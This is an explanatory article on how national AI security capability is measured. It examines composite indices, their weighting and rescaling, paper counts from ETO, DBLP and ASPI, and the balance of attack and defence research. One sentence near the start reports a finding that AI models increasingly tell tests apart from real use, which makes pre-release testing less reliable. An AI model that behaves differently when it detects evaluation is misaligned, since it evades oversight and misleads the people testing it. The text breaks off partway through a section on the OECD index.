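# Measuring a country's AI security capability: paper counts and the alternatives

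## What a national AI security score tries to measure

A national AI security score rates how well a country can keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm and keep AI systems out of the hands of attackers. Research institutes, universities and consultancies publish such scores, usually within broader rankings of AI governance or readiness, and governments and newspapers quote them. Most are composite indices, which rescale, weight and combine several indicators into one score. Some indices count research papers and patents, while others count laws, institutes or reported incidents. They generally do not measure how much harm a country has prevented.

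A national AI security score leaves out the harm that a country's protections prevented because nobody has that figure. An official who wants to know whether her country is better protected than its neighbour would ideally compare the harm that each country's protections stopped last year. But a faulty product that an inspector kept off the market, or an attack that a filter blocked, often leaves no public trace. The harm that did occur is a poor substitute, since a quiet year might reflect good protection, luck, very little use of AI, or the lack of any office that records incidents.

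Better data would help, but it won't be available soon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence on AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, and that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. The World Economic Forum points out in *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* that private companies hold much of the remaining information, and regulators see mainly what those companies volunteer.

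So the official uses proxies, which are things she can observe in place of the capability she can't. A proxy's usefulness depends on its validity, or how closely it tracks what it stands for.

### Safety, security, capability and readiness

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems that malfunction, behave in unintended ways or are misused. AI security means protecting AI systems, their users and their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from attack, theft and malicious use.

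*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, with safety covering accidental harm and security covering deliberate attacks. It uses an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that Bob can detect accidental damage. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but open to remote hacking, while a medical AI system may guard its data well but give biased advice. A country can likewise be good at AI safety and bad at AI security, or the reverse.

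Misuse is where the definitions collide. Bengio and colleagues put malicious misuse under safety and keep "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaked source code. Lin and colleagues class an attacker who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its filters as a security problem. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws the line by scope instead, with safety belonging to the whole system, people included, and security to the boundaries around its parts. On that reading, most of what AI companies' safety frameworks and the laws built on them call safety is really security. Britain changed the label outright in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. (An AI security institute, under either name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models.)

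Index makers mostly avoid having to separate safety from security by merging them. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries and jurisdictions. It has a single policy indicator for "Safety and Security" and enters general cybersecurity separately as a background condition. From this indicator alone, a reader cannot tell a country that checks medical software from one that guards model weights.

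A good score would track national AI security capability, which is a country's ability to find, prevent, contain and recover from serious harm to or from AI systems built or used there. AI researchers also use "capability" to mean what a model can do, but a country whose companies build the most capable models may have very little AI security capability.

A safeguard is a rule, technical measure or institution that reduces the chance or size of harm when it operates. A power to suspend a dangerous system, for example, protects nobody if the regulator has no staff to use it. Readiness means the arrangements in place before an event, not how well they work during one. *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at Oxford, is mostly a readiness measure in this sense. Many of its 59 indicators record that someone has reviewed a law,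 allocated resources or given "consideration" to a problem. A few cover what people do, such as whether the general population follows safe practices.

In some indices, "readiness" means readiness to use AI, not the ability to secure it. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira's review of nine indices, lists the components of the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which include fixed telephone lines, postal reliability and the average tariff rate. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) is presented as a readiness assessment, but it too mixes different things, combining laws and institutes with papers, patents and recorded incidents.

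### From money to harm avoided

Protection is the last step in a chain that starts with inputs: money, computer chips and trained people. These produce outputs such as papers, laws and institutes. Actions follow, such as when an institute tests a model, a regulator suspends a product or an investigator finds out why something failed. The outcome is that harm is prevented or reduced.

Suppose a government funds research on faulty medical AI. The researchers publish a method for spotting errors, a regulator uses it to test a product, the product fails and hospitals stop using it. Some patients avoid a wrong diagnosis. This process can stop at any step, and very often it will stop after the paper is published, because publishing does not oblige anyone to act. Patients in a country with no AI researchers can gain as much if their regulator reads the same paper and runs the same test.

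Measures near the end of the chain are therefore better evidence of protection, but they are harder to get. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual, says that index makers too often mix inputs with outputs. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. If the index is meant to measure innovation performance, it should include only the number of new products, or that number per unit of spending.

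Adeleke and colleagues say that their index records the existence and features of governance measures but does not assess whether they work. Each of the 17 policy indicators is worth up to 22 points. Up to 16 points are for the type and content of documents such as laws, strategies and guidelines. The other six are for government initiatives, with two points for each of up to three initiatives, regardless of their size.

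### Whose protection is it?

A company may train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell it to users in a third. The first country can demand tests before release and make the developer guard the model's weights. The second has authority over the data centre. The third cannot change the model, but it can ban hospitals from using it and help people it harms. An index that credits countries for the companies based in them will favour the first, and may overlook a third country that handles these tasks well.

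Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) splits AI sovereignty into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent, and a country can be strong in one of these and depend on other countries for the rest. Its AI law can also come from outside. Adeleke and colleagues accept the European Union's AI Act as equivalent to a national framework. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the higher of a member state's domestic and EU marks for legislation, so that no member gets credit twice. Both choices are reasonable, but they give countries the same credit for a shared law even if some enforce it better than others.

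### How a composite index comes together

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for building an index. Three of them produce the score: selecting the data, rescaling it, and weighting and combining it.

The makers first choose indicators. The handbook advises them to start from what they want to measure rather than from the data they have, which is hard in a young field. Adeleke and colleagues use 38 indicators, including the share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources, so a country can apparently raise its responsible AI score a little by adding hydropower. When the researchers left out one indicator at a time, dropping low-carbon electricity changed the rankings most, by a total of 34 places across all countries.

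Next comes rescaling, since nobody can sensibly add a number of papers to a number of laws. The common method, called min-max, puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

A min-max score gives a country's position relative to the worst and best performers, so one extreme performer can push the other countries' scores closer together. If the lowest country publishes 50 papers and the highest 2,050, a country with 1,050 scores 50 out of 100. If the highest country instead publishes 10,050, the country with 1,050 scores only 10, even though its own output is the same.

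The makers then weight the parts of the index. Adeleke and colleagues give 60% of the weight to government policy, 10% to the work of civil society organisations and 30% to background conditions such as the rule of law. The scheme derives from an exercise for the first edition, in which team members divided 100 points among the parts of the index. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", including equal weights, since treating everything as equally important is also a judgement.

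Last, they combine the weighted scores, usually by adding them up. Under addition a strong score makes up for a weak one.

An example with two invented countries shows how much these choices can matter. Country A publishes a great deal, while Country B publishes less but does better on incident reporting and deployment controls. Incident reporting is the recording and sharing of AI failures and misuse. Deployment controls are the powers and mechanisms to approve, restrict, suspend or withdraw an AI system before or after release.

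| | Papers | Incident reporting | Deployment controls | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 20 | 30 | 46.7 | 64 |
| Country B | 40 | 60 | 60 | 53.3 | 48 |

With equal weights, A scores (90 + 20 + 30) ÷ 3, or 46.7, and B ranks higher with 53.3. With 60% of the weight on papers and 20% on each of the other two indicators, A scores 54 + 4 + 6 = 64 and B scores 24 + 12 + 12 = 48. The ranking reverses even though neither country's indicator scores have changed. If the other two indicators share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once papers carry more than about 41% of the weight.

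The makers could also use a geometric mean, which for three equally weighted scores is the cube root of their product. This lowers the totals of countries with uneven scores, so A falls to 37.8 while B barely changes, at 52.4. However, it doesn't correct for badly chosen weights. With 60% of the weight on papers, A still leads by about 53 to 47.

Real rankings shift in the same way. An audit of the index by Adeleke and colleagues recomputed it with different rescaling methods and weights. Norway stayed first throughout. Even after the auditors dropped the most extreme results, the United States (27th) ranged from 21st to 33rd, China (42nd) from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa (77th) from 48th to 79th.

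A different choice of indicators can have a much larger effect. In the same summer of 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai announced an AI governance index in *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), with the United States first and China second. The index covers 40 economies and gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. It also credits countries for supplying open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for helping poorer countries with digital infrastructure. The other index does not count these things, though they may be good things to do, and an official who saw only the two league tables could not tell.

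### Five questions for any indicator

An official who cannot check a score against harm avoided can still question its ingredients.

1. Does the measure move with safeguards or with wealth? One of the six parts of the score in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* draws on population, income per head, foreign investment and AI investment. A country could rise on these without adding a single safeguard. A link with wealth does not sink an indicator by itself, because rich countries can afford more inspectors. The useful test is whether the indicator moves when safeguards change and wealth does not.

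2. Is a higher value clearly better? For working inspectors, probably yes. For reported incidents it is unclear, since a rise may mean more harm or merely better record-keeping. The makers have to pick a direction before they rescale, and if they pick wrongly the index will punish countries for looking.

3. Can it be observed in most countries? Adeleke and colleagues fill gaps in their outside data mainly with averages from countries of similar region and income. For Palestine, which lacked eight of the 15 background indicators, changing how they treated the gaps moved its rank by ten places or more. Secrecy is a worse problem than missing statistics. Their index cuts a country's score by up to 10% for documented government use of AI that poses unacceptable risks, such as social scoring, but the evidence has to be public. A government that keeps its systems hidden may keep its points. Good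 work can vanish too: *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), the main report on the same index, makes no claim to capture informal or undocumented initiatives.

4. How cheaply can a country raise it without improving protection? On the ten-point scale for AI regulatory bodies in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an established body earns eight points and an announced one earns five. A press conference is thus worth half of full marks. Governments that care about their rank have every reason to collect such points first.

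5. Does it record a promise or an action? A strategy is a promise, and an order that takes a dangerous product off the market is an action. Laws lie in between. A binding provision, a clause that imposes an enforceable duty, commits a government to more than guidance does, yet someone still has to enforce it. The same study's scale for AI legislation handles this rather well, rising from two points for a law that a government has merely indicated, through six for adoption, to ten for full enforcement. Much of the recent growth in AI rules sits low on any such scale. According to a press text about the responsible AI index, which the EU-Africa Chamber carried as *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, 78% of the framework cases in Global South countries are non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. The World Economic Forum likewise describes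 countries with strong strategy documents and weak enforcement, and an index built from documents alone will rank them too high.

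## Paper counts: who leads depends on what is counted

Research papers are probably the easiest documents for an index maker to count. Databases list millions of them, and a computer can sort them by country because most authors give an employer's address on the first page. But three recent counts of roughly the same kind of work disagree about which country publishes the most on AI safety.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 AI safety articles from the United States and 6,772 from China for 2019 to 2024. But it counts more articles from China than from the United States on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, which took its papers from the computer science bibliography DBLP, puts China just ahead of the United States.

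| Count | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, AI safety, 2019–2024 | 6,772 | 11,829 | United States, by 75% |
| ETO, adversarial machine learning, 2019–2024 | 8,984 | 6,064 | China, by 48% |
| *Global Index for AI Safety*, DBLP data as of February 2025 | 9,521 | 9,319 | China, by 2% |

Someone who wants to write that America leads, or that China does, can find a real figure for either headline.

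### How ETO decides what is safety research

No journal or library category defines AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition. It covers research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions", with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions, and the monitoring and testing of deployed systems. The definition excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify.

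ETO's *Documentation* of its database explains how ETO uses its definition to count papers. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. Other researchers independently judged 256 of these using the same definition, and agreed with the staff 75% of the time.

ETO then wrote 83 rules of thumb, most of them keyword matches, and used them to roughly label thousands of articles. It trained a statistical model on these labels and ran the model over the English-language AI articles in its database. On a validation set, 73.1% of the papers the model flagged belonged in the category (its precision), and it flagged 79.8% of the papers that belonged (its recall).

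If the model flags 1,000 papers, about 731 of them fit the definition and 269 don't. Those 731 are only 79.8% of the papers that fit, so about 916 fit in all and the model has missed 185. The two kinds of error partly cancel, leaving the total about 9% too high. These errors are much too small to explain an American lead of 75%, unless the model handles American and Chinese abstracts very differently.

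ETO tags most research topics in another way. It turns each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores how similar this is to the embeddings of Wikipedia articles on the topic. Adversarial machine learning appears to be tagged this way, and its tags don't match the safety tags very well. ETO's safety definition includes research on adversarial inputs, so one would expect most papers on attacks and defences to carry the safety tag too. Yet China has 2,212 more adversarial papers than safety papers, so at least that many adversarial papers must lack the safety tag. India also has more adversarial papers (3,848) than safety papers (2,327). An index maker shouldn't treat one count as part of the other, or add them together.

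### Why China leads the DBLP count

The *Global Index for AI Safety* used keywords based on the *International AI Safety Report* and DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to find papers, which it sorted into 13 topics. These include malicious use, attacks on physical systems and jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Another topic is privacy and data security, which the index names, along with alignment, as a focus of the recent surge in research. ETO mostly excludes privacy work.

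The most likely explanation is that China does better the more security research a definition includes. ETO's figures for neighbouring fields fit this. China leads in adversarial machine learning, and ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* found Chinese authors on 20% of cybersecurity articles from 2017 to 2022 and American authors on 17%. But the counts also differ in coverage. DBLP covers computer science, while ETO's database covers every academic field, and the index counts papers up to 2024 with no stated starting year. Separating these causes would require applying both definitions to the same database, which nobody seems to have done.

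China's lead in the DBLP count is also tiny, at 202 papers out of about 33,000 from all 40 countries. If keywords and a language model sort papers about as reliably as ETO's classifier does, a modest change to the keyword list could put the United States ahead.

ETO's language requirement has the opposite effect. Its Research Almanac, which publishes its counts, includes only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to get, and that figures about China need special care. So ETO undercounts China in both fields, by an unknown amount. The undercount matters for protection because Chinese inspectors are most likely to read papers in Chinese.

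### Addresses, citations and revised data

ETO assigns a paper to the countries where its authors work, whatever their nationality. A paper with one author in Beijing and four in Boston counts as one whole article for China and one for the United States. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks research in critical technologies, splits the credit instead. Under the rule in ASPI's *Methodology* (2024), China would get 0.2 of that paper and the United States 0.8. Whole counting helps countries whose researchers often write with foreign colleagues, including many small countries.

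Counting only highly cited papers changes the results again. ETO lets users restrict each list to the 10% of articles with the most citations in their year. In AI safety this raises the American share from 21% to 30% and the Chinese share from 12% to 16%. In adversarial machine learning China stays ahead, but its lead over the United States shrinks from 48% to 27%. In cybersecurity the United States moves ahead of China, with American authors on 31% of the top articles and Chinese authors on 25%.

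Plain counts reward volume, which is the reason for a citation cut-off. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, faced this problem in 2021, when the US Department of Defense wanted a quick way to compare countries in any field of science. Schmid's *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing* cites research suggesting that cash incentives for publishing had produced a glut of low-quality papers in China, so its method counts only papers in the top tenth by citations. For example, Germany published 1,060 papers on AI and machine learning in 2015, and 210 of them passed that year's cut-off of 18 citations.

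Besides counting papers, Schmid measured how densely a country's research organisations collaborate, how many organisations publish or patent at all, and how many patents the country has, weighted by the number of countries each patent covers. He chose not to combine these four measures into a single score. A country might lead the world in highly cited papers while its companies file few patents, and an average would hide this failure to turn science into products.

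Schmid also admitted that his method measures a country's ability to advance a field and leaves out what the country gets from abroad through trade or theft. This gap is serious for weapons and may be even larger for safety, because researchers publish safety methods for anyone to use.

Citation counts are also incomplete, because they measure attention from other researchers. An engineer who uses a paper to fix a product usually doesn't write another paper that cites it.

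Revisions to the data can also change a country's share. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the American share of AI safety articles at 40% for 2017 to 2022, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30% for 2018 to 2023, and the current figures put it at 21%. China had 12% each time. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 on ETO's numbers, so the falling share does not mean that American research collapsed.

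Some of the fall in share may be real, since Chinese output grew by 365% over the same years. But much of it must come from changes in the data, so comparing the published editions would overstate the decline. The 2018–2023 edition had about 45,000 safety articles, 30% of them American, or roughly 13,500. The current edition has 11,829 American articles, even though it drops 2018, when the field was small, and adds 2024. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that between the two editions ETO rebuilt the way it matches authors to organisations and countries, which lowered some counts. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications.

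### Do papers follow money?

Many people suspect that paper counts follow a country's research funding more closely than its safeguards. Nobody appears to have tested this directly for AI safety. The existing evidence covers only parts of the claim and is weaker than one might expect.

*Research on artificial intelligence*, Draux's analysis for the data company Digital Science, says that Chinese and American dominance in AI papers "correlates strongly" with funding trends, but it gives no correlation coefficient. Its own figures don't fit this claim well. Between 2012 and 2020, the yearly number of AI research grants rose by 72% in both China (from 4,267 to 7,345) and Japan (from 3,755 to 6,465). But China's yearly AI papers rose from about 13,000 in 2012 to nearly 60,000 in 2023, while Japan's output has fallen slightly in recent years. The United States gave the most grants in 2020, yet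 China publishes more papers.

Grants and papers could still be linked. Draux counts grants, not their value, which can range from ten thousand dollars to ten million. Company budgets and university salaries also fund much AI research. But if each grant led to a roughly fixed number of papers, China and Japan should have followed similar trends.

ASPI makes the argument more broadly, calling China's research gains across 74 technologies "inseparable from investment decisions made years ago" and contrasting them with American cuts. This is plausible, and the Chinese publishing bonuses offer some support because they show authors responding to money, but ASPI does not test the claim against other explanations.

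ETO counts all AI papers as well as safety papers, which makes it possible to calculate the share of a country's AI papers that are about safety. Seven countries appear in all three of its top-ten lists, for AI research overall, AI safety and adversarial machine learning. The shares below come from those counts.

| Country | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | AI safety articles | Share | Adversarial machine learning articles | Share |
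|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 8,984 | 2.0% |
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 6,064 | 2.3% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 3,848 | 2.1% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 1,405 | 1.8% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 905 | 1.4% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% | 710 | 1.2% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% | 867 | 2.0% |

Adversarial machine learning makes up around 2% of AI research in most of these countries. The countries rank in almost the same order in that field as in AI research as a whole, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. A rating built on adversarial papers therefore mostly measures how much AI research a country does. However, the sample is only seven countries that all publish a lot, and smaller countries might not fit the pattern.

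For AI safety, the rank correlation is still high, at 0.79, but safety's share of a country's AI papers varies almost fourfold. If China gave safety the same share of its AI papers as the United States does, it would have about 20,800 safety articles, three times as many as ETO found. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a gap in earlier ETO data too, with safety making up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. The size of a country's AI research therefore can't fully explain how many safety papers it publishes. The difference could come from national priorities, or from a definition of safety that gives full credit for explainability and bias and hardly any for privacy.

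Funding alone does not seem to determine a country's rank. Japan ranked third in the world for AI grants in 2020 but comes tenth in ETO's safety table, behind Australia, France and Italy.

Ranking countries by share instead removes the advantage of size. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, the leaders by share are Singapore with 9.1%, Saudi Arabia with 8.3% and the United Arab Emirates with 7.7%. However, Saudi Arabia's share rests on 217 papers, while China and the United States have more than 9,000 each. A share gives some indication of a country's priorities, but staffing a testing laboratory takes a certain number of experts, whatever fraction of the country's researchers they make up.

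A proper test of the funding claim would follow several dozen countries over about ten years. For each country and year it would need the money that funders gave to AI safety research, the number of safety papers according to one fixed classifier, and a measure of safeguards that doesn't depend on papers. Models tested, products restricted and inspectors on staff would all do. A simple version of the equation is:

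log(papers) = country effect + year effect + a × log(funding two years earlier) + b × safeguards

The country effect accounts for lasting differences, such as the size of the university system, and the year effect for worldwide surges of interest. If *a* were large and *b* close to zero, paper counts would track funding, and an official could learn little from them about protection. If *b* were clearly above zero, an official could learn something about safeguards from the counts that the budget doesn't already show.

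A worried government may fund research and hire inspectors in the same year, so the two rise together and the equation can't separate them. Cases where only one changes would help, and the American research cuts that ASPI describes might be one. If American safety papers fall two years after the cuts while the government tests as many models as before, that would be good evidence for the funding claim. For now, the safeguards series is too short, since the oldest AI security institutes date from late 2023.

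### Attack papers and defence papers

Counts also mix papers that break AI systems with papers that protect them. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 review articles on AI security and privacy into attack and defence. After duplicates were removed, 644 of the 1,162 papers were on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another 21 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 but varied very widely.

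The imbalance is larger in conferences devoted to security. Security venues as a group had 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, or 2.1 to 1. All four of the main conferences lean the same way:

| Security conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |

General AI conferences publish roughly equal numbers of attack and defence papers, and some, such as NeurIPS and ICML, publish slightly more defence papers. Computer vision is the exception, with 4.6 attack papers for each defence paper at CVPR, one of its main conferences.

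The overall figure of 1.24 is fragile because it depends on which reviews Zhang included. One review, of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, of methods that give mathematical guarantees of robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates left in, the 16 lists together give a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out the first review lowers that ratio to 1.10, and leaving out only the second raises it to 1.92. The skew at the security conferences is more convincing, since it appears at all four.

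Zhang blames the standards that researchers apply. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, so it is easier to produce and publish than a defence, which has to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models slow or inaccurate.

Zhang discusses the reasonable objection that a field has to know how systems fail before it can protect them, so a surplus of attack papers may simply mean that the field is young. Zhang answers that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when the field was maturing. That answer is fair for old topics, such as altered images that fool a classifier, but less persuasive for AI agents, where the threats are still new.

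A stronger objection to paper counts is that the field may already have enough published defences, and the bottleneck may be getting them into products, where they add cost and delay or need new hardware. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas. Fitting a defence into a running product is the step that protects people, but it rarely produces a paper.

ETO's count of adversarial machine learning articles therefore gives a country the same credit for a new way to fool a self-driving car as for a way to prevent the attack. Zhang does not break the papers down by country, so these data don't show whether China's 8,984 articles are mainly about attacks, mainly about defences or evenly split.

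### What companies keep to themselves

Companies may never publish the defences they use. Zhang points to a review of model theft whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack. A bibliography can't show whether companies have no defences or have good ones that they prefer not to describe to attackers.

ETO's company table suggests how much could be missing. The ten companies with the most AI safety articles include Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which build some of the world's most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish relatively few papers, and some of their work appears only on their own websites. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, an open research database that is one of ETO's five sources, and had to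 collect the company's work from its website. ETO also draws on preprint servers, which may include some of that work.

It is harder to establish whether companies are publishing less than they used to. Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They saw some evidence that publication declined generally between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention press reports that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons, though it had also shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products. Semafor had already reported that large technology companies were releasing fewer papers after ChatGPT came out.

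These observations concern AI research in general. The evidence on safety research is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite. In the dataset of Strauss and colleagues, 16% of company papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. Companies have less reason to hide a flattering safety result than a better training method. But they seldom publish research on how their products behave once people use them. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with areas such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion.

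For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model sort the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI and clearly falling at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke's program had not visited. At least part of the fall may therefore reflect where Anthropic published its safety posts.

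A national count has the same weakness. If an American company continues its safety research but stops publishing it, the American count falls even though the company's users are as safe as before. If the company closes its safety team, a multi-year count will barely move because it still includes the team's old papers.

### The case for counting papers

Paper counts have the advantages of being inexpensive and covering countries that publish no figures on inspections or incidents. Within a single edition of a database, they also show change over time quite well. According to ETO's current figures, Chinese AI safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while all Chinese AI articles grew by 119%. In the United States, safety articles grew by 66% and all AI articles by 35%. Safety is therefore a growing share of AI research in both countries, which a survey of laws or institutes could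 not have shown. ETO warns, however, that its data for the latest two years may be incomplete.

Papers also show that expertise exists. Somebody who has published a good method for attacking or testing language models can probably test one for a government. A country without such people has to borrow them or spend years training them.

The strongest evidence for using publication data comes from ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, which counts papers in the top 10% by citations over a rolling five years. ASPI says the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research effort and points to its future position, but does not measure the current level of any technology. In the 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, China leads in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 the year before. Natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, is one of the three in which China took the lead.

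ASPI argues that the tracker has already proved itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model so good and reportedly so cheap that American technology shares fell sharply. ASPI's *Could've seen it coming* says that its data had pointed to China's strength before the release. China passed the United States in yearly share of highly cited machine learning papers in 2017, and between 2019 and 2023 it produced 36.5% of them, against 15.4% for the United States. Tsinghua University, where several of the key researchers behind DeepSeek's model had studied, ranked second in the world in machine learning.

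This is decent evidence that research strength comes before technical strength, though weaker than it sounds, because China led in 57 of the tracker's 64 technologies at the time. A Chinese success in almost any field would have seemed to confirm the tracker's prediction. A fair score would also count the fields where China led in papers and no Chinese product followed. In natural language processing, the field closest to what DeepSeek had built, the two countries were almost level in the tracker, at 24.8% for the United States and 24.1% for China. ASPI itself wrote that the leading AI companies were still mostly American, more than seven years after China took the lead in machine learning papers.

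DeepSeek's success was also in building a model, and nobody has shown that a lead in safety or security papers turns into better protection in the same way. The step from paper to use may well be slower for this research, because companies can sell products based on machine learning research, while a method for catching a dangerous fault often has no buyer until a regulator demands it. One could check whether the countries with the most highly cited adversarial papers in 2019 later ran institutes that found more faults in the models they tested.

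ETO advises against using its counts alone to decide which country is "ahead" in a technology. Even a careful count doesn't show who benefits from the research. Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* reported ASPI's finding in 2024 that Australia, Britain and the United States together were "on par with China" in adversarial AI. ETO's more recent figures are similar, with 1,273 highly cited articles for the three countries and 1,084 for China, although a joint paper by an American and an Australian counts twice in the three-country total. How much the American papers help protect Australia depends on whether the three governments share their testers and test results, which a bibliography doesn't show.

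## General AI rankings: Stanford, the OECD and Oxford Insights

A general AI ranking combines research papers with investment, computing power, skills and laws to rate a country's overall performance in AI. Three widely used rankings come from Stanford University, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. None of them has a separate heading for safety and security. A country can therefore rank high despite weak safeguards, as the United Arab Emirates seems to do on Oxford Insights' figures.

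### Stanford: papers at six conferences

Stanford's tool compares AI "vibrancy" in 36 countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. The latest edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extended the data through 2024 and cut the number of indicators. It has 23 scored indicators in seven groups, or pillars, down from 42 in eight, according to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. The United States leads with 78.60 points out of 100, followed by China with 36.95 and India with 21.59, according to Aigazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*. The next update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

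The 2024 methodology sets out the weights in full:

| Pillar | Weight | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, AI models, software projects |
| Economy | 22.9% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Semiconductor exports, supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | A national strategy, AI laws passed, mentions of AI in parliament |
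| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Papers submitted to six conferences |
| Education | 5.7% | AI degree courses taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Social media posts about AI and their tone |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among AI workers |

Stanford's responsible AI pillar rested entirely on conference papers and recorded no policies or actions. It counted each country's submissions on responsible AI topics to six conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest in machine learning, and FAccT, which deals with fairness, accountability and transparency. The topics included safety and security, but also fairness, privacy and explainability, so a paper on biased hiring software carried the same weight as one on preventing the theft of a model. The 2025 edition still has a responsible AI pillar, but the edition has about half as many indicators overall, so the pillar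 may draw on fewer conferences.

The pillar's weight was too small to affect the top of the table. For 2023 the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. If the United States had received nothing for responsible AI and China full marks, the United States would still have had at least 64 points and China at most 46. Further down, the scores were close enough for the papers to affect a country's rank. Only 4.6 points separated the United Arab Emirates in fifth place from Singapore in tenth.

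Fattorini and colleagues write that the pillar's conference counts don't fully represent a country's responsible AI, and that they included the pillar partly to encourage other researchers to develop better measures. The four senior team members who set the weights thought the subject important but gave it little weight, because the data covered some countries poorly and overlapped with the research pillar, so a responsible AI paper could earn credit in both.

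Stanford's website usefully lets users change the weights with sliders, but this can't produce a safety ranking. An official who set responsible AI to ten and everything else to zero would get a ranking of countries by submissions to six conferences, with all the weaknesses of other paper counts.

The policy pillar comes closer to measuring safeguards, but it counts every AI-related law equally, whether the law funds a research centre or bans a dangerous product. Stanford also combines this pillar with public opinion in a separate Policy, Governance, and Public Engagement Index, which the United States, Britain and Belgium led for 2023. Under the default weights, a third of that index comes from social media. Positive posts about AI raise a country's score, so complaints about unsafe products lower it.

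### The OECD: recommendations to governments

The OECD (2026) published its OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026. The index is meant to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have carried out the OECD's Recommendation on AI. It combines AI-specific indicators from the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, an online catalogue of national AI policies, with new ones.

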